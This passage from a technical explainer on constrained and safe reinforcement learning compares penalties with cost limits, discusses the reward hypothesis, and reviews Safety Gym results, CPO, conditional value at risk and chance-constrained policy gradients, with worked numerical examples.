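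With a penalty in place of the limit, the penalty arrives one step after the reward and shrinks by another factor of ten. The score is

0.1θ − 0.01λθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1λ)

| Penalty λ | Never fail (θ = 0) | Right controller (θ = 0.1) | Fail half the time (θ = 0.5) | Always fail (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.01 |

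At any penalty below 10, the best controller always fails. Above 10, the best controller never fails and takes none of the permitted risk. This agrees with the theorem, since the threshold formula also gives 10 for this system. The right controller achieves the best score only at a penalty of exactly 10, where every other controller achieves it too. A learner can therefore maximise its objective at that penalty with a controller that always fails.

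If the controller faced the same decision at every step instead of only once, the right probability would be about 9%, and all controllers would still score the same at a penalty of 10.

### Why strong duality does not help

Constrained Markov decision processes have a property called *strong duality* that seems to offer a stronger guarantee. It ensures that there is a penalty for failure at which the best penalised score, plus a credit equal to the penalty times the permitted risk, equals the best return under the constraint. In the two-state example, that penalty is 10. Every controller's penalised score is then 0 and the credit is 0.01, so their sum equals the right controller's return of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

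But only the values match, and the designer needs a controller. Strong duality guarantees that the right controller is among those with the best penalised score, but the others include some that break the limit and some that take less risk than it allows. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains the problem using rock, paper, scissors. If Bob plays each option a third of the time, Alice wins the same amount on average whatever she does. But if she played rock every time, Bob would change his play and beat her. Her only secure choice is to randomise as he does, although against his present play it is no better than any other. In the same way, the right controller is the one that still does well if the penalty changes in response to it, so a fixed penalty cannot single it out.

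This is a reason to keep adjusting the penalty during training, as many constrained learners do. Adjustment alone is not enough, because the learner can swing between a controller that is too safe and one that is too risky. Massiani and colleagues note that these methods typically assume the controller they find meets the limit.

Szepesvári also gives his own two-state example, in which the right behaviour in one state depends on how often runs start in the other. In the left state, the controller can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns a point but uses up some of an allowance. Runs that start on the right add to the allowance. If at least half of all runs start on the right, the controller should always move. If three quarters start on the left, it should move a third of the time, and if all do, it should never move. An ordinary reward cannot produce this pattern, because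 in an ordinary Markov decision process one controller is best for every starting point.

### Learners that are paid to be unpredictable

Several popular algorithms, including soft actor-critic, break such ties as a side effect. They add a bonus for the *entropy* of the controller's choices, which is zero if the controller always takes the same action in a state and highest if it takes all actions equally often. A setting called the temperature determines the size of the bonus. The bonus encourages the learner to try different actions, and it also changes which controller is best.

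In the two-state example, the bonus gives every penalty exactly one best controller. At a temperature of 0.01, that controller takes the risky action 12% of the time with a penalty of 12, the desired 10% with a penalty of 12.2, and 5% with a penalty of 13. The designer can now reach the permitted risk by adjusting the penalty. But the value of 12.2 is correct only for this temperature, and the same bonus adds randomness in states where it serves no purpose.

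With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty eliminates failure. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best controller then gives every action some probability, including actions that leave the viability kernel, so the exact guarantee of the earlier theorem is lost. The paper proves a weaker guarantee for deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. A large enough penalty pushes the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level, and once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in every state of the kernel is safe. A designer can therefore train with the bonus and then deploy a controller that always takes the most likely action, as engineers often do.

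The randomised controller is less reassuring, since the guarantee applies to each decision separately and small risks add up over a long run.

Raising the temperature can also undo the protection a penalty provides. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues showed this in a small grid with a cliff along part of its bottom row, where the controller loses a point for every step until it reaches the target or falls. For any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature made the controller unsafe again. When the penalty was sufficient, a higher temperature moved the most likely path further from the edge, because states beside the cliff offer fewer safe actions and so less entropy. This detour took longer, and at very high temperatures the most likely path never reached the target.

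They then tested whether this distance protects against disturbances absent from training. In one task, a controller had to balance a pendulum and earned more reward the closer the pendulum leaned to 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. Leaning past 90 degrees counted as failure and carried a penalty of 90. Controllers trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright, earned less reward and survived stronger random pushes. A simulated one-legged hopper also became more robust and hopped more slowly. Some hoppers stood still and collected only the reward for staying healthy. The evidence for robustness comes entirely from experiments, because the theorem does not cover noise.

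### Ranking controllers with a single number

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, investigated whether a more sophisticated reward could do what a simple penalty cannot. They considered scalar Markov rewards, which are single numbers that depend only on the current state and action, and looked for one that ranks all controllers in the same order as the instruction "maximise this subject to that". This instruction ranks any controller that meets the limit above any that breaks it. Controllers that meet the limit are then ranked by return, and those that break it by how close they are to meeting it.

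There is a proof that such a reward almost never exists. The exceptions are cases where the instruction doesn't affect which controller is chosen, such as when every controller meets the limit or the cost signal ranks controllers exactly as the return does.

In the room with two routes, if falls are limited to 1%, the fair coin toss between the routes (8 points) should rank first, the long route (6 points) second and the short route, which breaks the limit, last. No scalar reward can produce this ranking. Half of the coin-toss runs follow each route, so the coin toss's average score is halfway between the scores of the two routes and cannot be higher than both.

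Skalse and Abate's general theorem has a similar basis. If any scalar Markov reward reproduces a ranking that depends on several signals, then a weighted sum of those signals reproduces it too. A weighted sum trades risk for return at a fixed rate. A limit on falls has no fixed rate, because an extra fall makes no difference below the limit but rules the controller out above it.

Attitudes to risk are also hard to express with a reward. Someone may prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this preference by applying a curved function to the total, so that each further point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the return of every possible run. A Markov reward can only rescale the return or shift it by a constant.

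These results concern rankings, which Skalse and Abate distinguish from the much easier question of whether some reward makes a given controller optimal. For any deterministic controller whose action depends only on the current state, such a reward exists: give 0 for the action the controller would take and −1 for any other. But a designer can write this reward only by knowing the right action in every state, which is what the learner was supposed to find out. A scalar reward also cannot make a randomised controller, such as the one that takes the risky action 10% of the time, the only optimal one.

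Skalse and Abate consider rankings more important because learners seldom find the best controller in a complicated task. The reward therefore has to rank fairly good controllers above bad ones. This argument is persuasive for a robot that learns from camera images, but weaker for a small problem that a computer can solve exactly.

Some goals that seem impossible to express as a reward can be expressed by adding information to the state. For example, a robot might be allowed to pass all obstacles on the left or all of them on the right, but not to mix the two. No reward that depends only on its position can express this, but one that also depends on which side it chose first easily can. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes recent work that adds a running total to the state, so that a controller can aim to keep that total within a range. Adding information to the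 state in this way doesn't work for a 1% limit on falls, because the limit applies to the whole collection of runs, and the record of a single run doesn't contain the average over the others.

### Whether failure has a price

Many researchers in reinforcement learning still hold that reward is sufficient. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything people mean by goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) went further and proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) disputed this, partly on the grounds that a single numerical reward can encourage unsafe behaviour.

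*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) replaced the general argument with exact conditions. It starts from someone's preferences between possible histories, and between gambles over histories, and proves that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents these preferences if and only if five axioms hold. The first two are that the person can compare any two gambles and that the comparisons never run in a circle. The third, independence, is that a preference between two gambles survives when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. The fourth, continuity, is that if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The fifth is that putting the same step in front of two futures scales the difference between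 them by a factor that depends only on that step.

Continuity means that a finite penalty can represent how bad a failure is. If the robot's owner would give up 4 points to avoid a 2% chance of a fall, but not to avoid any smaller chance, then the owner values a fall at −200 points. Once the owner settles on this penalty, it belongs in the reward, and a separate limit on falls can only make the result worse by the owner's standards. This approach fits many ordinary failures, such as dropping a parcel with a known replacement cost. A NeurIPS meta-review of *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings* (2020) similarly accepts that constraints can typically go into the reward, but adds that specifying them directly is often much easier.

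Bowling and colleagues use a small decision problem to show that limits on expected cost violate independence. The room example shows the same violation. If the robot may fall in at most 1% of runs, the long route is better than the short one, because the short one breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin is flipped first, and the robot chooses its route on heads but must take the long route on tails. If it takes the long route on heads too, it earns 6 points. If it takes the short route on heads, it earns 8 on average and falls in exactly 1% of runs, so this plan is within the limit and is better. The preference between the routes on heads has reversed because of what would have happened on tails.

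A supporter of the reward hypothesis can fairly say that the limit is at fault here, because a 2% chance of falling down the stairs is just as bad for a robot at the fork, whichever way the coin might have landed. But designers are often given a limit to meet. A regulator may set a maximum accident rate because the people affected cannot agree on how to weigh an accident against other outcomes. Bowling and colleagues take no side on whether all reasonable goals satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to rule out goals whose parts cannot be compared or measured on a common scale, and recommends being open to other ways of stating goals.

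Some people would say that no finite penalty is large enough for certain failures. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies preferences under which even the slightest chance of one terrible outcome is worse than any safe alternative. These preferences violate continuity but satisfy independence, and representing them requires a reward with two parts. The controller with the lower failure probability always ranks higher, and expected reward only breaks ties. If there are finitely many states and actions and both parts of the reward are discounted, there is always a deterministic controller that is optimal from every starting state, whereas a constrained problem may have no such controller.

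Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives which allow no trade-off may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. The penalty theorem covers one such case. If a controller can avoid failure with certainty, a finite penalty picks out the same controllers as an infinite one. In the feed tank, the two penalties pick out different controllers because every controller has some chance of failing. Under a strict ranking by safety, a controller with a failure probability slightly below one in a million would rank above one with a probability of exactly one in a million, however much less smooth its outflow was.

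## Safety Gym: keeping total cost within a budget

In November 2019 OpenAI released a set of simulated tasks for testing algorithms that learn under a limit on unsafe behaviour. The announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that is fined for every collision. The fine is adjusted during training until the car's collision rate is acceptable.

Researchers still use these tasks and their successors in 2026. They usually measure safety by the average number of unsafe steps per run, which can stay within the limit even when some runs go badly wrong.

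### Robots, hazards and the budget

Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe three simulated robots in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Point turns and drives on a flat plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of highlighted buttons or push a box to a series of places. The simulator rearranges the room before every run so that the robot cannot memorise a safe path.

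The things to avoid are fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, wrong buttons, and hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through. A step has a cost of 1 if it includes any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise, so touching two vases at once has the same cost as touching one. The designer chooses which contacts count as unsafe. The easier version of the goal task has a vase in the room, but hitting it adds no cost.

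Every run in the standard experiments lasts 1,000 steps. When the robot reaches a goal, a new one appears and the run continues, according to the documentation of ALF, a reinforcement learning library. Hitting something does not end the run either. In the feed tank, by contrast, the first failure ended the run, so the total cost could never exceed 1.

Ray and colleagues set the limit at an average total cost of 25 per run, without discounting. A controller therefore counts as safe if the robot spends at most 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact on average, even if it hits something in every run.

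Ray and colleagues score each algorithm on the average return, the average total cost and the *cost rate*, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. Any controller that exceeds the cost limit ranks below every controller that meets it, however high its return. Among those within the limit, one controller beats another if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. They chose the cost rate because it includes every unsafe step the robot took while learning, but they acknowledge that a training run with large swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

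Ray and colleagues also argue for keeping cost separate from reward. Beyond some point, making a robot safer has little practical value, and a cost limit specifies that point, which a penalty does not. A cost for striking a person also stays relevant when the robot's task changes. But a designer can misspecify a cost as easily as a reward, and critics say that constraints only shift the specification problem from rewards to costs. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can also be used to learn costs.

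### A penalty that rises and falls

The simplest constrained algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier λ, the adjustable penalty on each unit of cost. Suppose that λ is 0.50, its step size is 0.01, and the latest batch of runs has an average cost of 40. The update is

λ ← 0.50 + 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.65

Suppose a shortcut through a hazard earns the robot 3 extra points but takes 5 unsafe steps. Before the update, the penalty was 0.50 points per unsafe step, so the shortcut was worth 3 − 5 × 0.50 = 0.5 points and the learner favoured it. The update raises the penalty to 0.65, which makes the shortcut worth 3 − 5 × 0.65 = −0.25 points, so the learner starts to avoid it.

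If the average cost then falls to 10, the next update is

λ ← 0.65 + 0.01 × (10 − 25) = 0.50

and the shortcut pays again. The controller can go back and forth across the limit in this way for a long time. Some algorithms reduce the swings by also making the penalty respond to the present excess and to how fast the cost is changing, much as a good thermostat does. Engineers call this PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative.

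The multiplier can also rise too late. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area. With a multiplier that started at zero, the robot roughly met its cost limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. The cost then rose sharply before the multiplier could adjust. In tests with a simpler robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the cost down but could substantially reduce the return.

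A fixed penalty was no easier to choose. With a penalty of 1, the four-legged robot accumulated very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

### Limiting each update

Achiam and colleagues proposed an algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), that tries to meet the limit after every update. One update works as follows.

1. Run the current controller and record its rewards and costs. From these, estimate how small changes to the neural network's parameters would affect the average return and the average cost.
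2. Consider only changes that alter the controller's action probabilities slightly. These changes make up the *trust region*, where the estimates are reasonably accurate.
3. Within the trust region, find the change that promises the largest gain in return while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. If the average cost is 22 and the limit is 25, the change may add at most 3.
4. If no change in the region can meet the limit, ignore the return and take a step that only reduces the cost.
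5. Check the proposed step against the recorded runs, and shorten it if the estimated cost is still too high.

The algorithm also uses a multiplier, but calculates it from scratch at each update rather than adjusting the old value, which avoids a lag.

Achiam and colleagues prove that if step 3 finds a solution, the new controller's average discounted cost exceeds the limit by at most

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

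where δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor and ε measures how much the new choice of actions can change the expected future cost, in the state where it changes most. The guarantee can be very weak. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. A cost of at most 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 at this discount factor, so the bound rules nothing out.

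Sampling errors can push the cost higher still. Achiam and colleagues added a learned estimate of the robot's chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, as a safety margin. In their experiments, CPO kept this stricter cost close to the limit, while the multiplier method often overshot or overcorrected.

### The 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on Safety Gym. They tested two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), each without any constraint and with a Lagrange multiplier. They also tested CPO. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks that contain hazards, relative to unconstrained PPO. "Excess cost" is the amount by which the average cost exceeds 25.

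| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods removed about 97% of the excess cost, while CPO removed only 41%. The multiplier methods therefore rank above CPO under the scoring rules, although they achieved between a quarter and a third of the return. With the walking robot, Doggo, PPO with a multiplier had a return of 0.00 and TRPO with a multiplier had 0.05. These controllers stayed close to the budget but did almost none of the task. Results were better for Point, where TRPO with a multiplier kept 57% of the return.

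Ray and colleagues blame CPO's poor result on errors in its approximations, which they think matter more in these harder tasks. But they left out the learned safety margin used in the 2017 experiments. They also tuned each algorithm by hand, ran each test only three times, and warned that better tuning could change the figures.

### What later benchmarks found

Several groups extended the benchmark. Gronauer (2022) built a similar suite of 16 environments on a free physics engine. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on current software as *Safety-Gymnasium* and added new robots, camera input, teams of controllers and tasks with a speed limit. They tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

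Their figures suggest that the 2019 ranking depended on the underlying algorithm. PPO with a multiplier met the limit in 14 of the 20 navigation tasks, while TRPO with a multiplier and CPO each met it in 8. During training, the total cost of PPO with a multiplier swung further above and below the limit than CPO's did. Adding PID control reduced the time it spent far above the limit.

Ji and colleagues write that every constrained algorithm kept its average cost within the limit for the speed-limit tasks. This is true of the average over the six single-robot tasks, but TRPO with a multiplier used 2.38 times its budget on the humanoid task. Its average stayed within the limit because it was under budget on most of the others.

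Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, attribute the swings to the falling multiplier and add a second multiplier that does not fall. Whenever the learner predicts that an action's cost will be too high, it samples small variations of that action and trains the controller towards one with a lower cost. The second multiplier sets the strength of this correction and keeps its value after the controller becomes safe, so the correction is at full strength if the controller becomes unsafe again. On the task PointGoal1, in which Point drives to a series of goals, the average cost fell from 21.3 to 12.6 and the return rose from 20.6 to 25.6 when they added this method to an existing algorithm.

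### The same average, different runs

Both average costs are below the budget of 25, but they don't show how many individual runs were. Liu and colleagues also report standard deviations over 500 test runs. The existing algorithm's was 24.4. If all its runs had cost between 0 and 25, with an average of 21.3, the standard deviation could have been at most 8.9, so some runs must have been far over the budget. The improved version's standard deviation was 16.7. It could have been at most 12.5 if every run had stayed within the budget, so some of those runs exceeded the budget too.

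On the equivalent task for Car, CPO had an average cost of 29.6, with a standard deviation of 108.5. Liu and colleagues note that CPO may need more training than they gave it, but the example shows that an average only slightly above the limit can hide large variation in cost.

The next table compares three imaginary controllers over 100 runs each. All of them meet the standard limit.

| Controller | Cost of each run | Average cost | Runs over 25 | Average of the worst 5 runs |
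|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 in all 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Rare disasters | 0 in 98, 1,000 in 2 | 20 | 2 | 400 |
| Small overruns | 0 in 96, 30 in 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 24 |

The benchmark gives the first two the same cost score, although the second spends two entire runs in unsafe contact.

The total cost of a run doesn't show when the unsafe steps happened. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two robot paths with similar total costs. One robot spends 8 steps in a row inside a forbidden area, while the other repeatedly touches its edge but never stays longer than 3 steps. The paper proposes measuring the longest unbroken unsafe stretch as a share of the run's length, taking the largest value in each batch of runs and averaging these values over batches.

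They then trained several algorithms on a small navigation task with an average cost limit of 5. Soft actor-critic with a multiplier finished within the limit, at an average cost of 3.3, while TRPO with a multiplier finished at 9.4. TRPO also had the higher cost rate during training, 0.24 against 0.20, so soft actor-critic was safer by both standard measures. But in the worst tenth of batches in the middle third of training, soft actor-critic's longest unsafe stretch averaged 63% of the run, compared with 22% for TRPO.

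This measure suits harm that builds up with exposure, such as overheating. In a collision with a person, the first step of contact may do all the damage, so how long the contact lasts matters much less.

### Averaging the worst runs

A common remedy is to limit the *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance. At a level of 5%, it is the average cost of the highest-cost 5% of runs, shown in the last column of the table. A limit of 25 on this average rules out the controller with rare disasters, whose worst 5% of runs average 400.

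This limit also controls how often a run goes over budget. If the average cost of the worst 5% of runs is at most 25, the lowest cost in that group is also at most 25. All other runs have costs no higher than that, so no more than 5% of runs can exceed 25.

A controller can satisfy a limit on the probability of an overrun and still fail a limit on conditional value at risk. The controller with rare disasters does this, since it goes over budget in only 2% of runs, within the 5% limit. The controller with small overruns goes over budget in 4% of runs and passes both limits. Preferring the second controller makes sense if cost measures harm. If every overrun is equally disastrous, for instance because it destroys the robot, the first controller is better because it overruns half as often. If the first controller's two disastrous runs cost 200 each instead of 1,000, its conditional value at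 risk would fall from 400 to 80, but its probability of an overrun would stay the same.

A limit on conditional value at risk is equivalent to a limit on failure probability only when the cost of a run is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise. A failure probability of 2% then gives a conditional value at risk of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 at the 5% level, so a limit of 0.4 is the same as a 2% limit on failure.

Learners also have very little data about their worst runs. Ray and colleagues updated the controllers for Point and Car after every 30 runs. The worst 5% of 30 runs is one or two runs, and the worst 1% is less than one. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that estimates of conditional value at risk become unstable as the permitted probability shrinks, and so does a direct count of overruns. Their algorithm uses the average μ and standard deviation σ of all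 the runs instead. For any distribution of costs with an average below the limit d, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that

P(cost ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

Tangri and Calliess report that only their method reliably met the probability limit during training in all three of their test environments. The method is cautious, however. To guarantee that the probability of exceeding the budget is at most 5%, it requires the average total cost to be about 4.4 standard deviations below the budget. With an average of 10 and a budget of 25, the standard deviation can be at most 3.4. Many controllers that exceed the budget in fewer than 5% of runs would fail this test.

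The inequality also requires the true average μ and standard deviation σ. If one run in 1,000 is disastrous, a batch of 30 runs has a 97% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the estimates of μ and σ will not reflect the risk.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead has the designer describe an acceptable distribution of costs, including how many runs may use up the whole budget. After each batch, the algorithm measures how far the observed costs depart from this description and calculates an upper estimate of the risk. If the estimate is low enough, the next update improves the return. Otherwise it only reduces the cost. Before measuring the departure, the algorithm replaces every cost above the budget with the budget itself, so a run that costs 26 and a run that costs 1,000 are treated the same. The test therefore depends mainly on how often overruns happen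 and much less on how large they are.

The table shows results from the last fifth of training on PointGoal1 and on PointCircle1, where Point has to circle without leaving a safe area. EVO is an earlier algorithm that fits a statistical model to the largest costs.

| Algorithm | PointGoal1: runs within budget | PointGoal1: return in those runs | PointCircle1: runs within budget | PointCircle1: return in those runs |
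|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 26% | 19.2 | 78% | 47.2 |
| EVO | 99% | 3.7 | 99% | 44.3 |
| SteinGate | 99% | 9.8 | 99% | 46.2 |

Keeping nearly all runs within budget reduced SteinGate's return by about half on the first task and by only 2% on the second. Chemingui and colleagues count runs from a controller that was still changing, so the percentages of runs within budget are not failure probabilities for a finished controller. A run can also contain up to 25 unsafe steps and still be within budget. If a single collision with a pillar counts as a failure, a controller could fail in every run and have 100% of its runs within budget.

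### High confidence in an average

A safety guarantee that holds "with high probability" may still only limit average cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the robot learns a model of how it moves and draws many possible versions of that model. Each new controller must keep its expected cost below a slightly tightened limit in every version. With enough versions, at least one is very likely to be close to how the robot actually moves, and the tightened limit allows for the remaining difference.

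They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every controller used during training keeps its expected cost within the limit, where δ is a confidence level the designer chooses. At δ = 0.025, the designer can be 95% confident that the average cost is within budget throughout training. The 5% covers the possibility that the model is wrong, and the average is over random starts and disturbances. The controller with rare disasters has an average cost of 20, so it would satisfy this guarantee at a limit of 25 even if the designer knew its behaviour perfectly, although two in every hundred of its runs would still cost 1,000.

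The proof assumes normally distributed disturbances, a known bound on the error of the initial model and at least one controller that is safe from the start. Vignola and colleagues also tested a neural-network version, which the proof does not cover, on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. Starting from recorded drives, the car improved its return and kept its average cost within the limit. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, so a light touch counted for less than a crash. They leave limits on individual states, rather than on totals, for future work.

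## A humanoid and a drone: constraining the probability of failure directly

Two controllers each average one unsafe step per 100-step run. The first is unsafe for one step in every run, at a random moment. The second is unsafe for all 100 steps in 1% of runs and safe throughout the rest. A limit on the average number of unsafe steps does not distinguish them, and neither does a limit on the risk at each step, which is 1% for both. But the probability that a run includes a failure is 100% for the first controller and 1% for the second.

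A designer can limit the probability of failure indirectly, by setting a limit on the count strict enough to guarantee it, or directly, by training the controller on the probability itself. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) compared these approaches in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) developed a training method that accepts either kind of limit and ran the resulting controllers on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

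### From a count to a probability

Let N be the number of unsafe steps in a run of n steps, and p the failure probability. A safe run has no unsafe steps, and a failed run has at least one and at most n. If failed runs contain m unsafe steps on average, then E[N] = p × m. Since m lies between 1 and n,

p ≤ E[N] ≤ n × p

The left-hand inequality guarantees that the failure probability is at most δ if the expected count is at most δ. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) uses this to replace a chance constraint with a limit on the expected count.

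The converse is false, because a controller that fails in at most δ of its runs may still have an expected count as high as nδ. The second controller in the opening example meets a 1% limit on failure probability, but its expected count is 1, which is 100 times the strict limit of 0.01 on the count. If its failed runs stay unsafe for all 100 steps, it must fail in no more than one run in 10,000 to meet the strict limit.

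If the first unsafe step ends the run, as in the feed tank, m is 1 and the count equals the probability. With many other safety limits, the run usually continues after a violation. A robot that exceeds a speed limit or passes too close to an obstacle, for example, may stay outside the limit for many steps.

### The price of the stricter limit

The delivery robot's two routes show what a designer loses by limiting the count. As before, the short route earns 10 points and the long route 6. Each run lasts 100 steps. Suppose a failure means straying into a forbidden strip beside the stairs. The robot does this in 2% of runs on the short route and never on the long one, and it takes 10 steps to get out. The short route therefore has an expected count of 0.2.

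With a 1% limit on the failure probability, the robot can take the short route half the time, which earns 8 points. If the designer instead limits the expected count to 0.01, the robot can take the short route only 5% of the time and earns 6.2 points. It then fails in 0.1% of runs, a tenth of the 1% the designer was willing to allow.

Chen and colleagues' first theorem bounds this loss. Let P be the best return under the chance constraint and P̂ the best return under the strict limit on the count. Then

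P̂ ≤ P ≤ P̂ + λδ(n − 1)/n

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier of the strict problem, is the return gained per unit of extra allowance when the limit applies to the share of unsafe steps. The proof uses a third problem with a looser limit. Every controller that meets the chance constraint has an expected count of at most nδ, so the share of its steps that are unsafe is at most δ. The strict limit allows a share of δ/n. Moving from the strict limit to the loose one therefore adds δ(n − 1)/n to the allowance. The learner spends the first part of any extra allowance where it gains the most return, so the total gain is at most λ times the addition. The best return under the chance constraint lies between the returns under these two limits. The theorem assumes that the controller's neural network can represent any rule for choosing actions.

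In the room, switching every run from the long route to the short one adds 4 points and raises the share of unsafe steps by 0.002, so λ is 2,000.

| Limit δ | Best return, limit on probability | Best return, limit on count | Loss | Largest loss the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| 0.1% | 6.2 | 6.02 | 0.18 | 1.98 |
| 0.01% | 6.02 | 6.002 | 0.018 | 0.198 |

The loss shrinks in proportion to δ. When δ is zero, the chance constraint and both limits on the count require every step to be safe, so they permit the same controllers. Chen and colleagues point out that λ itself depends on δ. If safety requires giving up much more reward as the limit tightens, the theorem's upper bound may shrink slowly. The bound can also be far above the real loss, as it is here.

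The loss disappears only if some controller can be perfectly safe. Suppose every controller fails in at least one run in 1,000 and then spends 10 steps outside the limits. The lowest possible expected number of steps outside the limits is 0.01, so the strict limit has no solution for any δ below 1%, although the robot can meet a chance constraint as low as 0.1%. Paternain and colleagues show that the strict problem has a solution if some controller fails in at most δ/n of its runs, which is one run in 2,000 for a 5% limit and 100 steps.

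### A gradient for staying safe

Many learners improve a controller by following a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the network's parameters raise the return fastest. The policy gradient theorem lets them estimate this direction from sampled runs without a model of the environment, as long as the objective is a sum of rewards over steps. The probability of staying safe for a whole run is not such a sum. Paternain and colleagues wrote that they could estimate this probability from experience but had no straightforward way to optimise the controller for it. Constrained policy optimisation and its successors also need a gradient of the constraint. Chen and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of obtaining this gradient may be why most researchers limit expected costs instead.

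The missing gradient turns out to have a simple form. Let G be 1 if every step of a run is safe and 0 otherwise, so that the average of G is the probability of staying safe. Changing the network's parameters θ alters this average only by making some runs more likely and others less likely. The probability of a run is a product of the controller's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and θ affects only the action probabilities. Differentiating the average gives

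∇P(safe) = E[G × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change in θ that makes the action taken at step t more likely. After a safe run, the learner makes every action in it slightly more likely. After an unsafe run, it changes nothing.

Suppose the robot takes the short route with probability one half. Raising this probability lowers the chance of staying safe at a rate of 0.02, so the gradient is −0.02. In 1,000 typical runs, the 490 safe runs on the short route contribute +2 each, the 500 runs on the long route contribute −2 each, and the 10 failed runs contribute nothing. The average is −0.02, which matches the gradient. But each nonzero contribution is a hundred times larger than the gradient in magnitude, so the estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.06, three times the size of the gradient.

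Subtracting 1 from G leaves the expected gradient unchanged and makes the estimate much more precise. The safe runs now contribute nothing and the 10 failed runs contribute −2 each, which reduces the standard error to about 0.006. All the information then comes from failures, so the learner gets less of it from a controller that fails less often. Mestres and colleagues use a general formula that allows such adjustments.

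The chance constraint is difficult mainly for statistical reasons, because one yes-or-no result for a whole run gives little information about which of its hundreds of actions mattered. The mathematics is less of an obstacle. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier version of their work as, to their knowledge, the first to give an explicit gradient for the constraint, but Mestres and colleagues describe their proof of the general formula as standard and cite work from 1990 that used a similar argument. Counting only the first unsafe step in each run, as in the feed tank example, also turns the probability into an ordinary sum.

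Chen and colleagues reduce this problem with a second version of the gradient. For each action taken before the first unsafe step, it replaces the final outcome with an estimate of the chance of staying safe for the rest of the run, so the learner can use the safe part of a failed run. This matters most early in training, when a controller may rarely complete a safe run and the first version gives it almost no guidance. They prove that the weights on the actions vary less in total, but acknowledge that this only suggests the gradient does too, because the proof leaves out the ∇ log π terms. A poor estimate of future safety would also change the controller in the wrong direction.

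Their algorithm combines either gradient with an adjustable penalty λ on failure. In the navigation experiment, λ falls by 0.0001 after every safe run and rises by 0.0019 after every failed one. These changes balance when 5% of runs fail, the limit in that experiment. Chen and colleagues prove that the controllers produced during training meet the limit on average, provided the learner finds a nearly optimal controller for each value of λ before changing it. In the experiments, the learner took only one gradient step for each value.

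### The navigation experiments

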